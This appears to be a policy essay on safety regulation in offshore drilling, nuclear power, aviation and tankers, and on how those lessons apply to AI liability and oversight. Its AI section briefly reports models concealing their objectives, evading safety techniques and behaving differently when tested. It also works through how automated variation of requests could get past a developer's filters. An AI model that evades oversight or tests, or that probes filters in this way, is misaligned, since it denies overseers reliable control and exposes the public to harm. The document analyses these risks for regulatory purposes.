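The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated American offshore drilling until 2010, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties, issued drilling permits and enforced the safety rules. Graham and Reilly (2011), who chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that demand for revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often taken priority over safety. They also noted that, among five comparable countries, the United States had the highest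 reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest rate of reported injuries, which suggests that companies left many injuries unreported.

The agency also lacked people who understood the work. Between 1985 and 2009 the number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602, while MMS staffing stayed level or fell. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Regulatory Reform* (2012), the Gulf had about one inspector for every 54 facilities, while the much less active Pacific region had one for every five. MMS had published no analysis of offshore incidents for any year after 2000.

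At BP's Macondo well, the crew ran a pressure test to check whether cement had sealed the bottom of the well. The test showed a leak, but the crew misread it as a success and went on removing the heavy drilling fluid that was holding back the oil and gas. No regulation specified how to run the test or what counted as passing, and no official had to see the result before work continued. Officials and companies had also trusted the blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, despite years of documented warnings about such devices.

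A permit granted in advance was therefore a weak control over work whose risks changed daily. Norway and Britain had already moved towards requiring each operator to show how it would control the dangers of its own project. Norway's regulator can withhold consent if it doubts that a company has the expertise. Britain made its change after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 workers in 1988, and moved offshore safety from the energy department to the workplace safety regulator. The United States took a step in the same direction in 2010 with a rule requiring offshore companies to run a documented safety management system.

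The government also broke up MMS. By October 2011 one office collected royalties, a second handled leasing and a third, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, enforced the safety rules. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that Graham and Reilly had objected to the first stage of the reorganisation because every division still reported to the same senior official. They wanted an independent safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term that did not end with a presidency, but Congress never created one.

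In July 2026 the government partly reversed the split. The interior secretary's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, put leasing and safety back into one bureau and left royalties separate. Its stated aims include less duplication, better use of expert staff and the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The safety rules adopted since 2010 stay in force, and the Department of the Interior reports nearly 12,000 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025. Democrats and environmental groups object that the merger undoes a central reform (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

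According to the order, the main root causes of the disaster were company failures, not the structure of MMS. The commission did blame BP, Halliburton and Transocean first. But a safety regulator exists to catch such failures, and the commission found that MMS had neither the rules nor the expertise to do so. A better argument for the merger is that separating the offices may have made little difference. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes a gradual shift in political and social preferences towards oil production before the spill, and a separate safety bureau under the same political leadership would face that pressure too. This is also a reason to give the regulator the independence the commission proposed.

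Under either structure, regulators may still be drawn to jobs in the industry. Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that, seven weeks after the merger, the new bureau's acting director was about to leave for Halliburton. Drilling companies usually want to hire people who know enough to regulate drilling, though such a move is not evidence of favouritism.

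### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Its officials rotated through other posts in the ministry, so they had little time to become experts and good reason not to obstruct the ministry's policy. A separate government commission advised on safety standards. In 1990 it told designers that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electric power, because it expected workers to repair the power lines or generators.

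On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric, had assessed it against waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible, close to the height of the one that hit, but the company ordered more study instead of building defences. It gave the regulator that figure four days before the disaster.

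So the regulator depended on the company for the most important number in the safety case. It lacked the expertise to produce its own and the independence to insist on an answer. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the industry had captured the regulators, and called the disaster man-made.

Japan abolished the agency that year and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law restricts transfers of its staff back to ministries that promote nuclear power. New standards in 2013 required plants to prepare for larger tsunamis and for a long loss of power, and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Owners therefore had to win approval again before restarting plants that already held licences. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, because it could not rule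 out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

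## Whether accidents fell, and what the rules cost

Stricter approval rules like those Japan introduced in 2013 are worthwhile only if they make accidents rarer. Aviation and oil shipping have become much safer over the past half century. Nuclear power probably has too, but its worst accidents are so rare that nobody can measure a trend in them.

The aviation figures below give the number of passenger boardings on commercial flights worldwide for each passenger killed. They come from research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, described in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The tanker figures come from *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) by ITOPF, the tanker industry's non-profit adviser on spills.

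| Decade | Boardings per passenger death | Tanker spills of 7 tonnes or more, per year | Spills above 700 tonnes, per year | Oil spilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 350,000 | 79 | 24.5 | 3.2 million tonnes |
| 1980s | 750,000 | 45 | 9.4 | 1.2 million tonnes |
| 1990s | 1.3 million | 36 | 7.7 | 1.1 million tonnes |
| 2000s | 2.7 million | 18 | 3.2 | 196,000 tonnes |
| 2010s | 7.9 million | 6.3 | 1.8 | 164,000 tonnes |
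| 2020s | 13.7 million | 7.2 | 2.3 | 42,000 tonnes in six years |

(The aviation periods start two years before each decade, and the last one covers only 2018 to 2022. The tanker figures run to the end of 2025.)

A passenger's risk of death fell 39-fold over five decades, roughly halving every decade. Luck can't explain a fall that long, but the latest figure depends on very few accidents. In the two safest groups of countries, 123 of the 153 passengers who died in 2018–2022 were on one China Eastern flight. A single crash, such as the January 2025 collision at Washington, can therefore change the rate for a few years.

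Tanker spills became rarer even though ships carried more oil. ITOPF's figures leave out spills below seven tonnes, for which records are poor, and spills caused by acts of war. The six large spills in 2024, the most in any year since 1997, may be a warning. They probably include that year's spills from the uninsured barge *Gulfstream* and the two Russian tankers near the Kerch Strait, though ITOPF doesn't name the ships. The increase may also be chance. Large spills have averaged two a year since 2010. If they happen independently at that rate, a given year has a 1.7 percent chance of six or more, and the chance of at least one such year in a sixteen-year period is nearly one in four.

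American reactors also shut down unexpectedly much less often than they did in the early 1980s, according to INPO's figures. Counts of more serious events are hard to compare between countries. French operators report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 as significant for safety, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, yet hardly any appear in the database of the international scale for nuclear events. The number of unexpected shutdowns is also a better guide to dangers inside a plant than to outside ones, such as a flood higher than its sea wall. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl began with events inside the plant, and Fukushima with events outside it.

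### How much of the fall came from regulation

Barnett attributes aviation's safety record to extensive training, technology such as collision avoidance systems, and the work of agencies such as the FAA and the NTSB. Nobody can neatly separate the effects of technology and regulation, because regulators often make new technology compulsory. A second hull on an oil tanker, for example, is both a better design and a legal requirement. Airlines' fear of losing passengers probably contributed less to safety, since Borenstein and Zimmerman found that demand hardly fell after crashes.

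For tankers, the dates give a little evidence of whether the rules reduced spills. Large spills fell most between the 1970s and the 1980s, before the American law of 1990 and the double-hull rules, so those rules cannot have caused the largest improvement. The treaties of 1969 and 1971 may have helped, and so may the recession of the early 1980s, when ships carried less oil. The next big improvement, after the 1990s, fits the double-hull rules better, because owners were then replacing their single-hull ships. Groundings caused 30 percent of spills in the 1970s but only 8 percent since 2010. Second hulls could explain this change by keeping the oil in after a ship hit rocks, but so could better navigation. ITOPF gives most of the credit to the shipping industry, with governments in support, though an industry body might be expected to take that view.

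Comparing countries gives a better idea of what happens where oversight is weak. Barnett and Reig Torra divide the world's countries into three groups. In 2018–2022, about one passenger died per 2.2 million boardings in the third group, 36.5 times the rate in the first and about the same as the worldwide rate around 2000. Airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few makers, so most of the gap must come from how people fly, maintain and supervise them.

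This comparison exaggerates the effect of regulation because the researchers sorted countries by their safety records, which guarantees some gap between the groups. Poor countries may also have worse airports and older aircraft. But poverty can't explain the whole gap, because India, Jordan and the Philippines are in the second group, where the risk was about as low as in the first. The third group's risk roughly halved, falling about as fast as elsewhere. Most likely, better aircraft and equipment reduced the risk nearly everywhere, while local training and oversight determined how high it was to begin with.

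Comparisons between small and large operators are rarer. The clearest still comes from the Texas bonding rule, which changed the behaviour of small oil drillers far more than that of large ones.

### Evidence from American reactors

American reactors provide a test of whether stronger market pressure makes a dangerous industry less safe. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned the reactors, and state regulators set prices that largely covered the utilities' costs. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

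Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that changed hands with the change at those that did not:

effect of the sale = (after − before, sold reactors) − (after − before, unsold reactors).

Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at reactors that were sold, and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The estimated effect of the sale is a fall of 0.2, because shutdowns fell by 0.3 even at the unsold reactors. This method works only if shutdowns would have changed in the same way in both groups without the sales.

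Safety did not get worse after the sales and may have improved. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell relative to the unsold plants, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Electricity output at the sold plants also rose by about 10 percentage points. In an account of the study, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because a shutdown now cost them money. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to avoid shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so if each would have earned 2 cents above its cost, the owner loses $480,000 for every day the reactor is idle.

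Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side found that it got worse.

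This is decent evidence that profit-seeking owners don't always cut corners on safety, but much weaker evidence that market pressure could replace the regulator. Hausman thinks the result depends on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants, because that power is part of what makes a safety lapse expensive, and warns that it might not hold for a plant about to close permanently. Nor can anyone directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. A loss of $480,000 a day gives an owner a reason to prevent breakdowns, but also a reason to postpone shutting down for an inspection.

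A second study, Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022), examined whether reactors that spent longer under review for an operating licence had fewer incidents once running. A review that took 1 percent longer was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reported incidents a month. Reviews became longer after 1971, when a federal court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before the ruling and 46 months for those under review at the time. Benson estimates that a difference of that size is associated with about 27 percent fewer incidents.

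Benson says the study doesn't prove cause and effect, though it controls for a reactor's age and technical features. Reviews tended to take longer where state governments intervened in the licensing, and that scrutiny, rather than the longer reviews, may have kept operators careful afterwards. The incidents were also minor. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the extra years of review achieved nothing.

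### Why nuclear plants became so expensive

Manufacturers usually expect a product to get cheaper as they make more of it. A common formula for this is

*C* = *a* · *x*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the cost per unit, *x* is the total made so far, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each time *x* doubles, the cost changes by a factor of 2^(−*b*). For American reactors, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, put that factor at about 2.15, so costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Repeating a design did not help. For three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

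The study traced 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A 1988 government account attributed these costs to a growing number of safety rules, along with rework, design changes during construction and low morale. The study calculated the rules' share only for the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor, which made up 3 to 4 percent of the plant's direct costs.

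The cost of that building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30 percent of the increase came from safety staff and inspections interfering with work on the site. Another 30 percent came from research and development, including a redesign with a much thicker steel shell, and most of the rest came from workers getting less done for other reasons. Safety probably accounts for more than the 30 percent from interference, because the redesign was partly for safety as well. Some of that interference may not have been waste, since some of the inspections presumably caught bad work. One building is not enough to say what share of a whole plant's cost comes from regulation.

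A good deal of evidence suggests that poor management raised costs. In a survey at six plants built in that period, workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas, and crews getting in each other's way. At Vogtle in Georgia and an abandoned project in South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. Vogtle was expensive even though it had one of the newer combined licences, which came from a better licensing process. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that the researchers want designers to move more work into factories, which would avoid many late changes on site.

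If the technology itself made costs rise, they should have risen everywhere. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus tested this in 2016 with data on 349 reactors in seven countries. They considered the United States an outlier, with costs rising less in many other countries and falling continuously in South Korea, where one company designs, builds and runs all the plants. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of this study by its staff and a colleague, also mentions St. Lucie 2 in Florida. Its owner finished that reactor in six years at a competitive cost, even though it was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and had the same national regulator as more expensive plants.

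*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) rejects the original study's main conclusion. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and were not independently audited, and costs rose over time in almost every other country. The data also leave out interest during construction, which adds a great deal to the cost of slow projects. If a company spends $5 billion evenly over five years and borrows at 8 percent, the plant costs about $6.1 billion by the time it opens. Spreading the same spending over twelve years raises the cost to about $8.2 billion, but the study would record $5 billion in both cases.

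Koomey and colleagues are more convincing about whether costs rose. But costs still differ enough between countries, and between plants in the same country, to suggest that how a country organises its industry matters, and regulation is part of that.

### Deaths from replacing nuclear power

Making reactors expensive or closing them can also lead to deaths, because power companies may burn coal or gas instead. Germany decided to close its reactors after Fukushima. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier working paper version put the total at $12.2 billion and the additional deaths at 1,100 a year, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The death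 figure may be too high, since the later cost estimate is lower.

Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. If an accident costs $200 billion, the larger estimate for Fukushima, and a euro is treated as a dollar, the closures would be worth their cost only if they prevented one such accident every 25 to 67 years. At the NRC's working figure of one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation, the 17 reactors Germany had in early 2011 would together have had one damaged core about every 590 years, and not every damaged core does $200 billion of harm. The true risk would have to be roughly ten to twenty times the NRC's figure for the closures to be worth their cost.

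Japan also burned more fossil fuel after 2011, while its reactors stood idle. It relied more on gas than Germany did, and gas pollutes the air less than coal, so we can't simply scale up the German figures. Japan still better illustrates the drawbacks of safety regulation, because reactor owners there had to meet new standards before restarting, whereas Germany's closures were a political decision about whether to have nuclear power at all.

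### Whether regulation stalled a safer technology

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, argues more broadly that the world gave up large benefits when nuclear construction stalled. Costs had been falling and construction accelerating until the late 1960s and 1970s, when both trends reversed. Benson finds that American rules and review times began to grow quickly at about the same time, around 1970. If looser rules had let companies keep building, nuclear plants would have displaced a lot of coal, and even with a somewhat higher accident rate, they might have killed fewer people than that coal did.

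The assumption that looser rules would have kept construction going is weak. High interest rates and lower forecasts of electricity demand also led American companies to abandon reactors, and 40 percent of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island, as Koomey and colleagues note. More recently, cheap natural gas has threatened even existing plants. Bad management would also have remained a problem under any rules.

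Public fear is harder to measure, but it may matter most. Three Mile Island did little damage outside the plant, yet regulators paused licensing until February 1980 and construction productivity fell sharply. Germany closed its reactors because of an accident in Japan. So a country that relaxes its rules and then has a serious accident could lose its own nuclear industry and damage those of other countries. Regulation clearly made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but the evidence does not show that lighter rules alone would have produced a much larger industry.

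### The American attempt to speed up licensing

The United States is now trying lighter procedures. In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its rules and license reactors faster. Congress had already pushed for lighter procedures in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final in October 2026. It lets companies applying to the NRC to build commercial reactors use results from demonstration versions authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense). Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026).

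A second rule, which the NRC finalised on October 30, changes the hearings at which opponents can contest a licence. These hearings often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in about six months, and it will announce a target date at the start. Hearings will begin soon after the NRC agrees to hear an objection, rather than after its staff finish their technical review (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). The standards for getting a licence stay the same.

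Larger changes are still proposals. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 553 pages of new licensing rules, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported a proposal that would cover existing plants as well as new ones. It aims to remove outdated requirements and base more decisions on estimates of risk. Relying more on these estimates would let the NRC concentrate on the largest known dangers, though not on any that the estimates leave out.

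The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the hearing rule "preserves public participation" while making the process more efficient. Supporters can also point to a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, which Benson summarises. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections about the substance of an application and found merit in only four major ones, which seems few for years of argument.

Cohen drew the opposite lesson. Objections about preventing or containing accidents added about 11 months to the wait for a construction permit, while procedural objections added no measurable delay. Cohen concluded that licensing was slow mainly because the NRC's staff were working through real doubts about safety, and warned that proposals to streamline it might threaten safety. On this view, holding hearings alongside the technical review is sensible as long as a target date doesn't push the staff to settle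 a question before they have an answer.

Faster hearings may also save less money than their supporters hope, because a company waiting for permission to build has not yet borrowed most of the construction cost. The expensive delays come later, when someone changes the design while crews are on site.

Accidents alone are unlikely to show whether the new approach has made reactors less safe. The earlier estimate was one damaged core per 19,000 years of reactor operation. Even if the new approach doubled that rate, the chance that 94 reactors would run for a decade without core damage would fall only from 95 to 91 percent. The NRC's count of precursors could reveal a problem sooner, if the rewritten rules still require plants to report them.

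## How AI resembles the three industries and where it differs

Proposals to regulate AI often cite reactors, airliners or oil tankers as precedents. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI failures could do more harm than the developer could pay for.
2. Customers, investors, insurers and courts cannot take more from a firm than it owns.
3. Industries in that position needed other controls, such as licences, compulsory insurance and duties to report.
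4. AI therefore needs such controls too.

Company law limits what a firm can lose, and the judgment-proof model is based on that limit. The claims about AI developers' finances and about history need evidence. Even if those claims are true, the argument does not show which controls would work for AI.

### Whether a leading developer could pay

*Frontier developers* are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Among them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides the best information about its finances. It published a prospectus in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

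Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but it had much less money that it could pay out quickly. It had $131 billion before the share sale, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The sale raised about $81 billion more, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. Anthropic could therefore pay out at most about $212 billion quickly.

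| Harm | Example | Share that $212 billion would cover | Share that owners with $1.75 trillion could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62 billion | BP's bill for Deepwater Horizon | All | All |
| $200 billion | Higher estimate for Fukushima | All | All |
| $1 trillion | Hypothetical AI catastrophe | 21 percent | All |
| $5 trillion | Hypothetical AI catastrophe | 4 percent | 35 percent |

On these figures, Anthropic could have paid BP's bill three times over. The claim that a leading developer could not pay depends on harm of several hundred billion dollars or more, which no AI system has caused. Anthropic treats such harm as possible. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the company's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning gives no dollar figure, and it is weak evidence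 of how likely the harm is, because companies selling shares have a legal reason to mention every danger they can think of.

Victims might also collect much less than $212 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, mostly to get computing power, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments outside that total. If the company failed, its suppliers would compete with victims for the remaining money. Suppose it had $212 billion left, victims had lost $500 billion and suppliers claimed $300 billion. Divided in proportion, the money would give victims about 27 cents for each dollar they had lost, compared with 42 cents if suppliers claimed nothing. (Suppliers would probably claim far less than the full commitments, because they could rent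 their computers to someone else.)

BP could pay its bill over several years, partly by selling assets. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Most of its market value reflects profits that investors expect later, and those profits could disappear if customers left or a government stopped it from running its models.

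Insurance would not fill the gap. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company admitting that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

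For prevention, however, the important figure is how much the owners would lose, whether or not victims receive the money. In the earlier worked example, spending on care rises roughly with the square root of that loss. If the same formula applied to a $5 trillion catastrophe, a developer with $1.75 trillion to lose would spend about 59 percent of the best amount on care, whereas the $2 billion firm facing $50 billion of harm spent only 17 percent. By this calculation, there is less reason to worry about the richest developers than about small oil drillers, as long as the developers judge the risk correctly and expect someone to trace the harm to them. There is much more reason to worry about a company with $20 million that adapts a powerful AI model someone else has released.

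### Which failures markets already punish

Customers notice when a model writes bad code or invents facts, and they can quickly switch to another one. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several of its models at a time when a rival's model was impressive. The effect came quickly but was mild, since revenue still grew about 45 percent in three months.

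Business partners can also protect themselves by contract. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses whatever their size. Some insurers are also trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors, according to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Tran explains that insurers find it easiest to cover harm when they can identify the victims and measure the loss.

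Strangers have none of these protections. If a criminal uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, and the criminal may be a customer with no complaint about the product. Customers can even push a developer to take less care. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model to do more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

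Investors can now respond to incidents at a company that does little besides AI, and economists can measure the response. But shareholders can't easily force the company to take more or less care. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the co-founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. This could protect an expensive safety decision from impatient investors, but it could also protect managers whom investors consider careless.

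### Whether the three industries needed other controls

The history supports only a narrower version of the argument. Airlines can insure against most crashes, and Exxon could pay for most or all of the harm from its Alaskan spill. The Price-Anderson Act limited nuclear liability, so it did not remedy weak liability. The best examples of firms that could not pay are small oil drillers and owners of a single, badly insured ship.

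The Texas bonding rule and the gap in air safety between countries are good evidence that controls can work where a lawsuit would not. How well each control would work for AI depends on features of AI that reactors, aircraft and ships may not share.

### Eight features compared

| Feature | Reactors, airliners and tankers | AI | Effect on the older controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the cause | Usually possible from wreckage or records | Possible from a developer's logs, harder for copies and products with several makers | Weakens lawsuits; strengthens the case for compensation funds |
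| Number of operators | Few nuclear operators, many airlines and shipowners | Few frontier developers, very many users and adapters | Strengthens checks on developers; weakens licensing of every user |
| Physical site | A plant, aircraft or ship | Large data centres for training, but a copy can run elsewhere | Weakens inspection after release |
| Copying | Slow and expensive | Almost free once a developer publishes the model | Weakens recalls; strengthens the case for approval beforehand |
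| Deliberate misuse | Mostly outside the safety calculations | A central danger | Weakens failure estimates; strengthens security rules |
| Time between designs | Years or decades | Often months | Weakens approval of each design; strengthens checks on the company |
| Known failure modes | Long records, with serious omissions | Poorly understood and changing | Weakens numerical targets; strengthens reporting |
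| Limit on harm | People aboard and nearby, cargo or nuclear fuel | No obvious physical limit | Weakens caps and insurance; strengthens the power to stop operation |

**Tracing an AI failure** may sometimes be easier than tracing an oil spill. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can record every request and answer, whereas investigators still do not know who owned the barge *Gulfstream*. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a model released by an American company. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the American company is liable too. Exclusive liability could settle this by naming one company in advance, as it does when it makes a reactor's operator liable instead of its suppliers,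 but it would not help if nobody could tell which model an attacker had used.

**There are few frontier AI developers**, as there are few nuclear operators in the United States, so it is practical to inspect them all. But with fewer companies to share a loss, each must bear more of it. A $200 billion loss split equally would come to $2.1 billion per reactor among 95 reactors, but $40 billion per developer among five AI developers. AI developers also compete for the same customers, unlike most of the utilities that founded INPO, so they have more reason to keep their methods and mistakes secret.

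A regulator can send inspectors to a data centre, much as it sends them to a nuclear plant, but they learn little about a model by looking at the computers. The regulator's power to stop a model from being used depends on who has a copy. If only the developer runs the model, the company can withdraw it everywhere within hours, faster than airlines could ground the 737 MAX. Once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with suitable computers can keep and run a copy. No later order will retrieve every copy, so a mistake in approving the release is hard to correct.

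Even approval before release may come too late. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research. Outsiders cannot see this use, and a dangerous model could cause harm before it is released. The comparable control in nuclear power is the licence to load fuel, which a plant needs before its reactor can run.

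**Deliberate misuse** is one of the main dangers of AI, and it undermines calculations that treat failures as accidents, such as the FAA's analysis, which leaves out sabotage. Suppose a developer has two independent filters, each of which misses one harmful request in 1,000. A single harmful request has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting past both. Someone who automates a million independent variations has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the wording that worked. Besides testing the model, the developer can watch for users who keep trying and suspend their accounts.

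The rules on who pays for misuse also differ between the industries. The oil treaties exempt a shipowner from liability when sabotage by outsiders causes a spill, but Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators stay liable for harm by third parties if the operators failed to provide adequate security. They think AI companies should also remain responsible for harm from misuse. The nuclear rule suits AI better, because a developer can foresee misuse and make it harder. But the rule would discourage companies from publishing model weights, since they cannot control what people do with a copy.

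**New models arrive much faster than new aircraft.** If a review took a year and a developer replaced its model every four months, the model would be three versions old by the time reviewers approved it. Regulators could instead check the company's methods and its power to stop a model, as offshore regulators in Norway and Britain check how an operator manages danger. AI developers have the advantage of gathering evidence from use much faster than aircraft makers. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model, they reach a billion in ten days, while an airliner fleet needs centuries to fly a billion hours. Common failures therefore show up quickly, but rare ones may not, especially if they occur only when a skilled attacker causes them or the model has unusual freedom to act.

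**Engineers understand valves much better than they understand AI models.** Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave may decline. Unlike a valve, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its safety research, so one fault could weaken both the system and the checks on it, just as one flood can disable both generators.

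Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's software standard, DO-178C, as a model for AI. The standard requires documents that trace software from its requirements through development to testing. AI developers could keep similar records of their tests and decisions, but a trained model has no separate lines of code that carry out each requirement. So the records would show that a company had been diligent, but would give less assurance about what the model will do.

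**The lack of a clear upper limit on harm** causes the most difficulty for insurance. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how rocket launches are insured. The FAA estimates the *maximum probable loss* from a launch and makes the company insure third parties against it, up to $500 million or whatever the market offers at reasonable cost. The government may pay up to $1.5 billion more, adjusted for inflation, and the company owes anything beyond that. The FAA can estimate the loss because a rocket has a known path and a known amount of fuel. Nobody can reliably estimate the loss from a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Human extinction, which Anthropic's prospectus also raises, would leave nobody to compensate, so only prevention could help. It is the most speculative of these dangers, and there is no record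 from which to calculate its probability.

### Objections to the comparison

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less weight on controlling developers. They expect AI to be transformative and expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They see making models behave as intended as only one defence, and think resilience must become central, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Hospitals and water companies, for example, could strengthen their own systems instead of relying on every developer to prevent every attack.

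The argument for resilience is persuasive where anyone can copy a model. Resilience also has precedents in nuclear power and oil shipping, where a reactor's containment building and a tanker's second hull limit the damage after something has gone wrong. But it can shift costs onto potential victims. If 10,000 utilities each spend $1 million on protection against a danger that a developer could remove for $500 million, they spend $10 billion in total, 20 times the cost of removing it. The developer has no reason to remove the danger unless someone charges it for the risk. If the dangerous model is already public, the utilities may have no alternative to protecting themselves.

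Slow adoption could also provide some protection. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) makes this case, and treats safety as a major reason adoption lags. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Caution may still delay AI in some kinds of work, but it is no longer safe to assume that it will in power or water systems.

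Other critics object to nuclear comparisons in particular. Kierans and colleagues accept Kapoor's point that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and separate catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI, but reply that they are comparing AI with power stations. This comparison avoids a misleading analogy with an arms race, but it answers only part of the objection, because reactors also have physical constraints and accidents with an identifiable place and time. More usefully, they match each liability rule to a type of harm and borrow from several industries instead of copying one.

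Tran doubts that any national system would be enough for harm that crosses borders, because victims might live under different laws from the developer and have weaker courts. Tran uses Louis Pauly's scheme, which sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly governments must respond. A reactor accident is relatively simple but has long-lasting effects, and private insurance with government backing can cover part of it. An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could be complex and fast, more like a financial crisis, and require several governments to act together within days. Strict liability and shared funds might still help to compensate victims, but Tran warns that rivalry between governments makes agreement difficult. Rivalry was less of a problem for the oil treaties, since no country expected tankers to determine which countries had the most military power.

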